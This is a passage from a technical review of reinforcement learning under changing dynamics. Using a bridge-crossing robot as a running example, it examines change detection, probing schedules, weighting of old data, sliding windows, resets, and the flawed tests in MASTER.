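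Their solution sets two thresholds on the evidence for a change, $B$ and a higher one, $A$. Below $B$, the learner follows the best policy for the old dynamics. Between $B$ and $A$, it takes the action in each state whose outcomes differ most between the old and new dynamics, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Above $A$, it switches to the best policy for the new dynamics. If the evidence falls back below $B$ before reaching $A$, the learner returns to the old policy. The middle policy is greedy, in that it picks the most informative action in the current state without planning a route to a state where the learner could learn more.

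This rule works well at the bridge. Suppose the robot crosses on schedule while its CUSUM is zero, and on every trip while it is positive. Before the repair, each scheduled crossing starts a run that averages 2.4 crossings, including the first, before the CUSUM returns to zero. To keep the time lost at 0.05 minutes per trip, the robot has to take the detour 45 times between runs. After the repair, about two in three scheduled crossings start a run that ends in the alarm. The average delay falls from 375 trips to about 85, and the time lost falls from 13 hours to two and a half.

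The schedule is necessary because a CUSUM stays at zero while the robot takes the detour, so it would never exceed $B$. Banerjee and colleagues mostly use other statistics. One of them, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, adds one at every step and then multiplies by the likelihood ratio. On the detour the ratio is 1, so the statistic rises by one per trip even though the robot gathers no evidence. With $B = 20$, the robot would cross when the statistic reached 21. A success would raise it to 39.6 and the robot would cross again, but a failure would reduce it to 4.4 and send the robot back to the detour for 16 trips.

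Banerjee and colleagues tested the two-threshold rule on stock control. A shop orders goods each day and pays for unsold stock and for lost sales, and at an unknown time the pattern of demand changes. A shop that sells its last three items cannot tell whether customers wanted three or ten. They measured each rule's extra cost relative to an oracle that knew the change point. In six settings, this extra cost was 29 to 43 percent lower with two thresholds than with one. In one setting, the oracle's cost was 4,229, the single-threshold rule's was 5,678 and the two-threshold rule's was 5,051. Some advantage was certain, since they tuned all thresholds for the lowest cost and a single threshold is the special case $A = B$. The two-threshold rule also requires knowing both the old and the new dynamics.

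Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, extend the idea to a learner that knows neither. They first argue that a learner can come close to an oracle by following the best policy for the old dynamics until it detects the change, then switching. If no reward exceeds $M$ in size, the loss is at most about $M$ times the average detection delay. This loss is small only if the information number is large. For a robot that always takes the detour, the information number is zero and the delay is infinite, so the argument gives no guarantee.

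Their algorithm, Two-Threshold Adaptive Q-Learning, learns a policy by Q-learning and records the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of its rewards over a baseline period. To detect a fall in reward, it then updates

$$W_n = \min(0,\; W_{n-1} + R_n - \mu_0 + \eta\sigma_0),$$

where $R_n$ is the latest reward and $\eta$ sets how large a fall the learner tolerates. When $|W_n|$ exceeds the lower threshold, the learner follows a policy designed for detection and stops updating its values. Above the higher threshold, it raises an alarm, resets its table of values and learns again.

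For stock control, Chen and colleagues propose keeping the shelves full as the detection policy, because full shelves reveal both rises and falls in demand. The next table compares this policy's detection delay, in days, with that of the learned reward-maximising policy. False alarms occurred in at most about one percent of runs.

| Average daily demand | $\eta$ | Delay with full shelves | Delay with the learned policy |
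|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 2 to 4 | 0.3 | 19 | 175 |
| Rises from 2 to 4 | 0.1 | 20 | 100 |
| Falls from 4 to 1.8 | 0.92 | 96 | 228 |
| Falls from 4 to 1.8 | 0.7 | 26 | 53 |
| Falls from 3 to 1 | 0.9 | 49 | 165 |
| Falls from 3 to 1 | 0.7 | 18 | 22 |

Keeping shelves full helps detection most when demand rises, because a shop with little stock sells out and does not record the extra demand. When demand falls, unsold goods pile up under either policy, and choosing $\eta$ well can matter more than choosing the policy. When demand fell from 4 to 1.8, detection was faster with the learned policy at $\eta = 0.7$ than with full shelves at $\eta = 0.92$.

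This weakens the paper's main comparison. Chen and colleagues found that the two-threshold algorithm earned more than a single-threshold version after demand fell from 4 to 1.8, but they used $\eta = 0.92$. With $\eta = 0.7$, there would have been much less delay for the second threshold to remove. The baseline is also a problem because it comes from rewards under the learned policy. Full shelves have higher holding costs, so switching to them can lower the reward even if demand has not changed. The detector would then treat the drop in reward from its own probing as evidence of a change. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds for a false-alarm share of about one percent, which limits the problem in their tests, but a new task would need the same calibration.

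### Probes on a fixed schedule

DARLING, by Gerogiannis and colleagues, separates probing from learning. It wraps around any reinforcement learner designed for fixed dynamics, with or without a transition model. In most episodes, this learner acts and learns as usual. At regular intervals, DARLING runs a probing episode with random actions and sends the data only to the change detector. After an alarm, it restarts the learner and clears the detector's records.

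For each combination of state, action and step within the episode, the detector records the rewards and, for every possible next state, a series of ones and zeros showing whether the environment moved there. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this makes 4,400 series. The detector checks each series for a shift in its mean, using a version of the generalised likelihood ratio test.

The guarantee depends on two conditions, reachability and separation. Reachability means that random actions lead to every state at every step with probability at least $p_{\mathrm m}$. As printed, this cannot hold at the first step, where the learner is always in its starting state, so the condition presumably concerns later steps. It is demanding there too. If only one of four actions leads onward at each of ten steps, random play reaches the end about once in a million episodes. Separation means that change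 points are far enough apart for the detector to find one change and collect a fresh baseline before the next. The required gap grows as $p_{\mathrm m}$ shrinks, because collecting $n$ observations of one combination takes about $An/(p_{\mathrm m}\alpha)$ episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions and $\alpha$ the share of probing episodes.

Under these conditions, the dynamic regret over $T$ episodes is of order

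$$\sqrt{S A H^3 N T},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms, for $S$ states, $H$ steps per episode and $N$ changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a better order. DARLING does not need to know $N$ in advance. Comparable restart methods that are given $N$ have bounds that grow as $T^{2/3}$. MASTER, an earlier method that also does without $N$, claimed a square-root bound, but Gerogiannis and colleagues report an error in its proof.

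The share of probing episodes after $k-1$ restarts is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sqrt{kSAH}}{2\sqrt{T}\,(\log T)^2}.$$

Like the best rate at the bridge, it falls with the square root of $T$. The reward lost to probing is then at most of the same order as the reward that the inner learner loses anyway while it learns. But the formula does not account for the likely size of a change or the reward that would be lost to it. If the fork is the only state, the formula gives one probing trip in about 12,000 for a robot that makes 10,000 trips, whereas the earlier calculation gave one crossing in 16. The formula suits the limit of very long runs, and 10,000 trips is too few.

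Gerogiannis and colleagues also cover environments with too many states to visit, by assuming that rewards and transitions depend linearly on $d$ known features. The detector then has to monitor only $d$ state-action pairs for each step, provided their features are linearly independent. Random actions must reach each pair with probability at least $1/(2d)$, so at every step they must land on one of the $d$ pairs at least half the time.

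DARLING was tested for 50,000 episodes in five environments with small tables of states and five with linear structure. It earned more total reward than every competing method in all the piecewise-stationary tests, and also did well under drift. The hardest schedule had up to 659 changes, or one every 76 episodes on average. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost all their tests violate the conditions of the theory.

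Detection probably did not produce these results. In an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the formula gives one probing episode in 2,618 until the first alarm. That is 20 probing episodes in the whole run, which supply 200 observations for 400 combinations. With the published threshold, the detector needs at least 14 observations of the same combination to raise an alarm, even if an outcome goes from never happening to always happening. If the experiments followed the formula, the detector can almost never have raised an alarm in environments of this size, and most of DARLING's lead must have come from the learner inside it. Running that learner on its own would show how much the probes add.

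### Faults that the current task does not reveal

A hidden change may have no effect on the present task and matter only when the task changes. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* calls a change dormant if the robot's present policy produces exactly the same distribution of trajectories with and without it. This is guaranteed if the policy never visits a state-action pair for which the old and new dynamics differ. Suppose a worn motor delivers only a fraction $g$ of each command. If the policy always sends that motor a command of zero during the present task, the motor delivers zero whatever $g$ is. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two trajectory distributions is then zero, so no test can tell them apart, however long the robot waits.

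The paper's method, Evidence-Gated Matched-Pulse Transport (EG-MPT), uses a library of short test movements, each aimed at one motor. For each movement, a model predicts the response of a healthy robot and that of a robot whose motor has a known fault. Let $\mathbf h$ be the difference between these two predictions, and $\mathbf r$ the difference between the actual response and the healthy prediction. The score

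$$\frac{\langle \mathbf r, \mathbf h\rangle}{\|\mathbf h\|}$$

is large when the robot deviates in the way the fault would make it deviate. EG-MPT sorts the scores into a few categories and uses them to update the probability that each motor is the faulty one, assuming that at most one is. It then picks the next test by how much it should reduce the expected loss on future tasks, relative to its cost.

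The same scores provide an estimate of $g$, but only when the category favours a fault in the motor under test. To compensate for the fault, EG-MPT multiplies the motor's commands by $E[g]/E[g^2]$. If $g$ is known to be 0.35, the factor is 2.86. If the motor is equally likely to be healthy or at 0.35, the factor is only 1.20, because the full correction would badly overdrive a healthy motor. For each possible future task, EG-MPT also computes a lower bound on the return and uses a fallback policy if the bound is too low.

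Experiments on six simulated bodies compared EG-MPT with random test selection and six other selection methods, all using the same library and budget. The table gives the percentage of faults detected.

| Body | Random tests | Best of the six others | EG-MPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8.5 | 32.5 | 55.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.5 | 33.5 | 75.0 |
| Hopper | 88.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Humanoid | 3.5 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
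| Swimmer | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Walker2d | 30.5 | 77.0 | 73.5 |

Detecting more faults did not always lead to a higher return. On Ant, the method with the highest return detected only 6 percent of faults, while EG-MPT detected 55.5 percent and had a slightly lower return. EG-MPT's main strength seems to be estimating the size of a fault. Averaged over four bodies with motors at 0.35, it reached a return of 0.906 without any further tests after diagnosis, and no other method exceeded 0.770. Its advantage disappeared when faults were mild. In two other simulated systems with motors at 0.70, two competing methods had the same loss, because the response to such a fault is hard to distinguish from noise.

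The lower bounds on return were less reliable. In tests with fault sizes that the calibration data did not include, the actual return fell below the bound in 27 percent of cases. The rule that restricts when a score may affect the estimate of $g$ reduced this rate only slightly, from 29 percent, but it increased how often the robot used its fallback policy instead of a repaired one from 15 to 64 percent of cases.

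## Weighting data by age

Even when an alarm is correct, the robot still needs a rule for how much to rely on its 200 old crossings. The simplest rules weight data by age alone, counting recent data in full and older data less or not at all. The right weight for older data depends on how much the dynamics have changed and how much new data the robot has.

### The best weight on old data

Yang and colleagues work out the answer for a single number, such as the success probability $p$. Suppose the learner has $n_o$ old observations and $n_f$ fresh ones, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and that the old mean differs from the present one by a shift $M$. The learner gives the average of the old data a weight $\beta$ and the average of the fresh data the remaining $1-\beta$. Its expected squared error is

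$$\mathcal{E}(\beta) = \beta^2 M^2 + \beta^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n_o} + (1-\beta)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n_f}.$$

The first term is the bias from mixing in the old value, and the other two are noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$\beta^{*} = \frac{\sigma^2/n_f}{M^2 + \sigma^2/n_o + \sigma^2/n_f}.$$

The table applies this to a robot with 200 old and 20 fresh crossings. It uses $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the variance of a single crossing at $p = 0.5$. The last three columns give the typical error (the square root of $\mathcal{E}$) for the best weight, for the fresh data alone, and for all 220 crossings weighted equally.

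| Shift in $p$ | Best weight on old data | Error, best weight | Error, fresh data only | Error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.034 | 0.112 | 0.034 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.054 | 0.112 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.077 | 0.112 | 0.097 |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.365 |

With no shift, the best weight is 200/220, which counts every crossing equally. After the fall from 0.9 to 0.5, discarding the old data loses very little useful information.

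The formula also shows that the old data are worth $\sigma^2/(M^2 + \sigma^2/n_o)$ fresh observations. The 200 old crossings are worth about one and a half fresh ones after a shift of 0.4, and 67 after a shift of 0.05. This number never exceeds $\sigma^2/M^2$, however much old data the learner has, so a million old crossings would be worth fewer than two fresh ones after the larger shift and at most 100 after the smaller one.

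However, the learner does not know $M$. It can estimate the shift as the difference between the fresh and old averages, but this difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n_o + \sigma^2/n_f}$, or about 0.12. The learner can therefore detect a shift of 0.4, which is more than three standard errors, but cannot tell a shift of 0.05, which is less than half a standard error, from no shift.

Putting the observed difference straight into the formula makes the robot discard too much old data, because noise alone adds 0.014 to the squared difference on average. If nothing has changed and the squared difference is 0.014, the formula gives the old data a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.91. The robot can subtract 0.014 first, but for a true shift of 0 or 0.05 the result is negative about two-thirds of the time. When that happens, it makes sense to treat the shift as zero and keep all the data.

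Keeping everything is also nearly the best choice for shifts that small. Yang and colleagues calculate when a window of the newest $w$ observations beats the full buffer of $N$. If a fraction $\rho$ of the buffer and a fraction $\rho_w$ of the window are stale, switching to the window lowers the squared bias by $M^2(\rho^2-\rho_w^2)$. It also raises the noise variance by $\sigma^2/w - \sigma^2/N$, because fewer observations remain. The window therefore gives the smaller error only if the shift exceeds

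$$M^{*} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1/w - 1/N}{\rho^2 - \rho_w^2}}.$$

If the window holds exactly the fresh data, $M^*$ simplifies to the standard error of the estimated shift, so discarding the old data helps only when the shift is larger than that error. At the bridge, $M^*$ is 0.12 after 20 fresh crossings and 0.05 after 200. An undetected shift can still make the robot choose the wrong route if $p$ was close to 0.625, but a shift of 0.05 can add at most 0.4 minutes per trip.

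The calculation leaves out changes in the policy, the approximations of a neural network and changes in how often each state is visited. Yang and colleagues use it to motivate their replay buffer experiments, not to predict the results.

### Resets, windows and discounting

A learner can limit the influence of old data with a fixed rule, without estimating the shift. A reset empties the buffer every $H$ observations. A sliding window keeps the newest $W$. Exponential discounting multiplies the weight of every stored observation by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 each time a new one arrives. All three weight data by age. If the observation of age $a$ has weight $w_a$, counting the newest as age 1, the effective sample size is $(\sum_a w_a)^2/\sum_a w_a^2$.

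| Rule | Weight at age $a$ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Reset every $H$ | 1 since the last reset, 0 before it | from 0 to $H$ |
| Window of $W$ | 1 if $a \le W$, otherwise 0 | $W$ |
| Discounting by $\lambda$ | $\lambda^{a-1}$ | $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ |

With $\lambda = 0.98$, discounting has an effective sample size of 99 crossings. A window of 99 crossings has the same effective sample size and the same average age, 50 crossings. The estimate for the weakened bridge falls below 0.625 once less than 31 percent of the weight is on stale crossings. On average this takes 68 crossings after the change with the window and 58 with discounting, which is faster because it gives the newest crossings the most weight. After 99 crossings the window contains no stale data, but discounting still has 14 percent of its weight on stale data.

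With a reset every 99 crossings, the robot makes at most 68 bad crossings after a change, and an average of 34 if the change is equally likely at any point between two resets. But each reset also leaves the robot with no data, even if nothing has changed.

These delays are all much shorter than the pooled table's 440 crossings but longer than CUSUM's 14. A window of 20 would match CUSUM, but the robot's estimates would stay poor for as long as a regime lasts. Suppose $p$ is 0.7, so that the bridge is the better route. A robot that remembers 20 crossings has a 23 percent chance at any given time of an estimate below 0.625, however long it has used the bridge. With 1,000 equally weighted crossings, the chance would be negligible. A fixed window cannot meet the need for a short window after a change and a long one otherwise.

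### The weighting behind a run-length belief

The run-length belief of Bayesian change-point detection adjusts the memory to the data. For each possible run length $r$, the detector has a prediction based on the last $r$ observations. If each prediction is a plain average and the learner weights it by the probability $P(r)$, then an observation of age $a$ contributes to every run length of at least $a$, with a share of $1/r$ in each. Its total weight is

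$$w_a = \sum_{r \ge a} \frac{P(r)}{r}.$$

In the earlier example, twenty crossings after the change, the odds were 3 to 1 that a change had occurred at exactly that point. If the only other possibility is no change, the run length is 20 with probability 0.75 and 220 with probability 0.25. Each of the 20 newest crossings then has a weight of $0.75/20 + 0.25/220 = 0.039$, and each old one has a weight of $0.25/220 = 0.001$. Together, the old crossings have 23 percent of the weight. The effective sample size is 33, and the estimate averages 0.59, which is low enough that the robot takes the detour. Eight crossings earlier, when the odds were 6 to 1 against a change, the old data still had 81 percent of the weight and the estimate was 0.82.

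A window of $W$ is the special case in which the learner is certain that the run length is $W$. Discounting also corresponds to a belief about the run length, $P(r) = r(1-\lambda)^2\lambda^{r-1}$, which has a mean of 99 crossings when $\lambda = 0.98$. A discounting learner never revises this belief, while a Bayesian detector revises its belief after every observation.

Under any run-length belief, an observation's weight never increases with age, because fewer run lengths include older observations. After a repair, the robot would therefore have to give each of the 20 crossings from the weakened bridge at least as much weight as each of the 200 older crossings, even though the older ones match the bridge again.

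### Why an optimistic learner needs wider margins

A guarantee on dynamic regret must account for the learner's actions as well as its estimates. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu prove such a guarantee for drifting problems with finitely many states and actions in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020). Their algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, adds a sliding window and "confidence widening" to UCRL2, the optimistic learner that Alami and colleagues restart after an alarm.

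The algorithm estimates transition probabilities $\hat p$ from the last $W$ steps. For each state-action pair, it accepts every set of probabilities $q$ that satisfies

$$\|q - \hat p\|_1 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(SAT/\delta)}{N}} + \eta.$$

The left side is the sum of the absolute differences, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the number of steps, and $N$ is the number of visits to the state-action pair within the window, or 1 if there were none. The constant $\eta$ is the amount of widening. Like UCRL2, the algorithm then follows the best policy for the most favourable accepted model. It recomputes the policy every $W$ steps, or sooner if it has visited some pair as many times since the last update as in the window before that update.

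Because the window covers steps rather than visits, data on a neglected action eventually drop out of it. If the robot took the detour for $W$ trips, the window would contain no bridge crossings. The margin for the bridge would then be at its widest, and the robot, which plans optimistically, would try the bridge again. The window therefore has much the same effect as a bonus for neglected actions.

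The need for $\eta$ comes from a flaw in averaging over a window. Cheung and colleagues prove it with an example that one can picture as two bridges over one river, exactly one of them open at any time. The robot can always cross in one step. Now let the bridges swap every 25 steps, and suppose the robot makes the following 100 attempts:

1. From the left bank, it tries bridge 1 for 25 steps while that bridge is closed. The bridges swap and its next attempt succeeds.
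2. From the right bank, it tries bridge 2, now closed, for 24 steps.
3. The bridges swap, and it tries bridge 1, closed again, for 25 steps. They swap once more and its next attempt succeeds.
4. Back on the left bank, it tries bridge 2, which has just closed, for 24 steps.

The robot has crossed twice in 100 attempts. On each bank, bridge 1 worked once in 26 attempts and bridge 2 never worked, so crossing appears to take about 26 attempts. Averaging the two regimes makes the river look almost impossible to cross, which was true in neither regime.

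This matters because the regret of an optimistic learner depends on the diameter of its model, which is the time it takes to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. For a window of $W$ steps, the diameter of the estimated model in the example grows in proportion to $W$. The usual margins of error help only partly because they shrink as data accumulate. Cheung and colleagues show that every model within these margins has a diameter of at least the order of $\sqrt{W/\log W}$, while the true diameter is 1.

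With widening, the learner can always shift a further $\eta/2$ of probability to a favorable outcome. At $\eta = 0.25$, it can assume that at least one attempt in eight succeeds, however many failures it has seen. The proof considers two cases at the start of each policy. If the true dynamics lie within the widened margins, the learner can choose a model with a reasonable diameter. If they do not, the dynamics must have changed by more than $\eta$ within the window, which can happen only a limited number of times under a limited variation budget. A large $\eta$ makes the second case rare, but reduces reward because the learner plans with overoptimistic models.

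Let $D$ be the largest true diameter and $B$ the total variation budget for rewards and transitions. With the best choice of $W$ and $\eta$, the dynamic regret is at most of order

$$D\,(B+1)^{1/4}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4},$$

ignoring logarithms. For 10 states, 4 actions, a million steps and a transition budget of 4 with fixed rewards, the recommended window is about 12,500 steps and the widening 0.25. But rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed $T$ by much, and for a diameter of 10 the bound falls below $T$ only after about 370 million steps, even with its constants and logarithms left out.

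The two-bridge example needs three swaps within one window. When regimes are much longer than the window, most windows contain no change. Cheung and colleagues note that this is why earlier analyses of piecewise-stationary problems did not need widening.

The best window depends on $B$, which the learner rarely knows. Cheung and colleagues address this with Bandit-over-Reinforcement-Learning, which splits the run into equal blocks. At the start of each block, it picks a window and a widening from a list, runs SWUCRL2-CW with them, and then uses the block's total reward to choose the next pair. The bound keeps the same order, even though the learner runs whole blocks with poor settings.

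A single $\eta$ for every state and action is also wasteful if only the bridge is changing. *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Dam, 2025) sets the widening for each state-action pair from an estimate of how much that pair's transition probabilities have varied. The method also forecasts the next transition probabilities and averages the forecast with the observed frequencies, using a weight it derives from the data. Its regret bound has terms of order $\sqrt{T}$ if a few common factors, such as the weather, drive most of the drift. Dam notes that without such structure, no algorithm can guarantee a better bound than $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

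This result has two limitations. The bound also contains the variation budget multiplied by the length of the longest episode, so the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ only if episodes stay short. The theorem that separates common drift from isolated shocks requires the exact change in every transition probability, but a learner has only noisy estimates for the state-action pairs it has visited.

### Continuous states and a real car

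In continuous problems the learner cannot count visits, so Iten and colleagues measure uncertainty with Gaussian processes in their theory and with ensembles of neural networks in most of their experiments. They propose two algorithms. R-OMBRL empties the buffer every $w$ episodes, and SW-OMBRL keeps only the last $w$ episodes. Both train the model and the policy on what remains, and choose the policy that maximises

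$$J(\pi,\mu) + \lambda\,\Sigma(\pi,\mu).$$

Here $J$ is the return that the model $\mu$ predicts for policy $\pi$, $\Sigma$ is the sum of the model's standard deviations along the predicted path, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the optimism. The second term rewards the learner for visiting regions where it has retained little data.

The learner cannot compute the drift term in the confidence lemma, but planning does not require it. The term adds the same amount to every policy's error bound, so it does not change which policy ranks best.

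For $N$ episodes, a variation budget $V$ and a maximum information gain $G$ from $w$ episodes, the dynamic regret is at most of order

$$N\sqrt{\frac{G^3}{w}} \;+\; G\,w^{3/2}\,V.$$

The first term comes from learning from little data and shrinks as $w$ grows, while the second comes from using stale data and grows with $w$. If $G$ is treated as a constant, the two terms balance at $w = \sqrt{N/V}$. With 10,000 episodes, the learner should keep 100 episodes if the budget is 1 and only 50 if it is 4. Iten and colleagues also give a choice of $w$ that does not require knowing the budget. It is proportional to $G^{1/4}N^{1/2}$ and gives regret of order $G^{11/8}(1+V)N^{3/4}$.

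If the learner keeps everything, $w$ equals $N$ and the stale-data term grows as $N^{3/2}$, faster than regret can grow. Iten and colleagues conclude that a learner has to limit old data. An upper bound alone cannot prove this, but the bridge example supports it. In the pooled table, it takes 2.2 bad crossings to offset each stale one, so if the old regime lasts for a fixed share of the run, regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

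The guarantee is also useless if the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, because the budget then grows in proportion to $N$, and both the best $w$ and the regret per episode stay constant. The guarantee is better suited to wear that levels off, as it does in the experiments' motors.

A first test with Gaussian processes used a pendulum swing-up task. From episode 10, the maximum torque fell rapidly to half its original value. Over five runs, average regret kept rising linearly for SOMBRL, the same kind of optimistic learner but with its full history, while both algorithms with restricted buffers adapted.

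Iten and colleagues then switched to neural networks and made the motors of a pendulum, a running body (HalfCheetah) and a hopping body weaken exponentially, at three different rates. To estimate the best possible return, they trained a separate policy to convergence at each of several fixed motor strengths. SOMBRL again accumulated much more regret than either of the other two algorithms. In additional environments, the motors kept their full strength at first, and all three algorithms performed about equally well until the decay began.

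These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the buffer, because the two new algorithms also move their network weights a fifth of the way towards fresh random values at fixed intervals, while SOMBRL has no forgetting mechanism. Iten and colleagues also tuned the reset period and the window length for the tasks, which a robot facing an unknown change could not do.

The last test used a fast radio-controlled car that had to turn and park at a target. At full throttle, the car parks best by sliding into place. From episode 14, the researchers gradually lowered the maximum throttle until the task became ordinary parking. After 30 episodes, R-OMBRL parked the car, but SOMBRL could not complete the manoeuvre. R-OMBRL also had a higher average return over six random seeds after the throttle began to fall. The researchers did not run SW-OMBRL on the car. The result shows that resets can work on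 real hardware, but only for gradual decay. Iten and colleagues leave abrupt and cyclic changes to future work.

### The cost of a fixed schedule

A learner with a fixed window loses reward in two ways. If it uses the $W$ most recent observations, it typically loses about $1/\sqrt{W}$ per step to estimation error, or $T/\sqrt{W}$ over $T$ steps. It also acts on stale data for up to $W$ steps after each change, which adds a loss of up to about $LW$ over $L$ regimes. The total loss is smallest when $W$ is of order $(T/L)^{2/3}$, which makes it of order $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. A learner that restarted exactly at every change point would lose only about $\sqrt{T/L}$ in each regime, or $\sqrt{LT}$ in total. For a million steps and 10 regimes, ignoring constant factors, that is about 3,200, compared with 21,500 for the best fixed window.

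Wei and Luo (2021) report in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* that earlier methods with fixed restarts, windows or discounting achieved $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ at best, even when given $L$.

Scheduled resets also discard more than necessary. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) improves a Q-learning method that resets all its values to the theoretical maximum at fixed intervals. Its "partial" restart raises each learned value only by the largest change the variation budget allows. If the budget allows a change of one minute, a full restart would make the robot assume that the detour might take 2 minutes, the shortest possible trip, whereas a partial restart would make it assume 4, which it could correct in a few trips. The paper's "adaptive" restart waits until the expected reward from relearning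 exceeds that from continuing.

With these changes, dynamic regret fell by 74 percent in randomly generated problems and by 91 percent in one designed to be hard to explore. However, the adaptive rule assumes that the learner can match its best past reward after a restart. On the road with the weakened bridge, the best average is 5 minutes instead of 2.8. If the robot still aimed for 2.8, it would keep restarting even when it was already taking the best route.

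### MASTER and its silent detector

Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, is designed to achieve the lower regret of a learner that restarts at the right times, even when the frequency and size of the environment's changes are unknown. It runs an existing learner designed for fixed dynamics. That learner must supply an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, which most learners like UCRL2 already compute.

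MASTER runs in blocks, each twice as long as the last. Within a block, it starts fresh copies of the learner at random and schedules them to run for different lengths of time. In a block of 1,024 steps, for example, each of the 64 slots of 16 steps receives a new copy with a probability of about one in eight, and each of the four slots of 256 steps receives one with a probability of about one half. At every step, the copy with the shortest scheduled duration acts and learns while the others pause. A fresh copy is not influenced by old data, so it will try actions that the long-running copy has abandoned. MASTER can detect large changes quickly from short copies and small changes from long ones.

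Two tests decide when to restart everything:

- **Test 1** compares the average reward of a copy that has just finished with the lowest optimistic estimate in the block so far. If the reward is much higher, something has improved, as when somebody repairs the bridge.
- **Test 2** compares the optimistic estimates with the rewards since the start of the block. If the rewards are much lower, something has got worse, as when the bridge weakens.

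Wei and Luo claim that the dynamic regret is at most of order $\sqrt{LT}$ or $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}$, whichever is smaller, where $\Delta$ is the total amount of change. No method can improve on these orders, even if it knows $L$ and $\Delta$. MASTER needs no such knowledge to reach them, except in problems that never reset to a starting state, where it has to know the largest diameter, or $L$ or $\Delta$. Its inner learner for these problems chooses the confidence widening adaptively and signals a restart if the total widening grows too large.

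The thresholds of the two tests turn out to be far too high. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, point out that rewards and optimistic estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can ever measure a difference above 1. The threshold of Test 2 is at least

$$\frac{18\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln T}{\sqrt{T}},$$

and that of Test 1 is three times as high. For a run of 100,000 steps, these minimum thresholds are 11.5 and 35.

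Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that the run must last at least 1.24 billion steps before the tests can detect anything. At three minutes per trip, the robot would need about 7,000 years. By their lemma, however, this figure applies only to Test 1. Test 2 becomes possible at about 80 million steps, which is still far beyond the robot's working life. Both figures are optimistic because they assume the lowest possible thresholds and the largest possible differences. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for a choice between two actions, the minimum is 143 billion steps. The regret bound also guarantees nothing for runs of up to $4 \times 10^{14}$ steps, because it exceeds $T$ once its constants and logarithms are included.

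This argument applies to any inner learner that meets MASTER's assumptions. The experiments cover only bandits, with five actions and up to 100,000 steps. Gerogiannis and colleagues varied the number and timing of the changes and averaged 4,000 runs for each setting. In the 100,000-step runs, MASTER detected no change in any setting, and its regret was close to that of a learner that restarted at random on one step in 20. Learners that restarted after an alarm from a generalised likelihood ratio test did better throughout.

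Those alarms caught fewer changes when the changes were smaller. With ten evenly spaced changes that moved average rewards by 0.1 to 0.4, one such learner declared 8.3 changes on average. In a harder version, where the worst action became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05, the same learner declared 1.2. It still had lower regret than MASTER, presumably in part because missing such a small change adds little regret per step.

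Restarts without a detector can also do well if the learner knows how often changes come. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that restarting at random achieves the best possible order of regret if the restart rate is about the square root of the change rate. With one change every 10,000 steps, the learner would restart about every 100 steps. This is consistent with the limit of $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for fixed schedules because the two results make different assumptions about how much regret relearning adds. The proof for random restarts requires a learner whose regret grows only logarithmically, or as a power of the logarithm. Such a learner finds the best action quickly because that action is clearly better than the rest. When the best actions are nearly equal, relearning takes longer and frequent restarts add more regret.

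Later methods keep MASTER's wrapper design but replace its tests with change detectors. *DAL* (2025) does this for piecewise-stationary bandits. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) presents a framework also called DAL and reports consistent gains in nine bandit settings, including over methods given the amount of environmental change in advance. DARLING applies the same design to problems with states.

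## Keeping old data for the parts of the environment that did not change

A window, a reset or a discount factor applies the same rule to all past data. If only one of 200 roads has changed, the robot discards or discounts good data on the other 199 roads to correct its estimate for the one that changed.

### A separate history for every entry

Maity and colleagues avoid this by choosing how far back to look separately for each part of the model. Their algorithm divides experience into deployments, which are periods of $H$ observations with fixed dynamics and rewards. The learner knows when each deployment ends, but not which entries of the model then change or by how much. For each state-action pair, it estimates the next-state probabilities as follows:

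1. It computes the observed frequencies in the current deployment, and a confidence set of all the distributions that are compatible with them.
2. It adds the previous deployment and computes a new confidence set from the combined data.
3. It goes on adding deployments, newest first, for as long as all the sets so far have at least one distribution in common. It never goes back more than $B$ past deployments.
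4. From the distributions that the sets of the longest such history have in common, it picks the one closest to uniform.

After $N$ visits to the pair, the confidence set contains every distribution $q$ that satisfies

$$\|q-\hat p\|_1 \le \sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda}{N}}, \qquad \Lambda = S\log 2 + \log\frac{8SA(B+1)(H+1)}{\delta},$$

where $\hat p$ stands for the observed frequencies, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ limits the probability of an error within a deployment. The learner selects a history for the pair's average reward in the same way, with an interval in place of the set, and uses the midpoint of the values in common. It then plans in the resulting model. For each stored deployment it needs only visit counts, next-state counts and sums of rewards.

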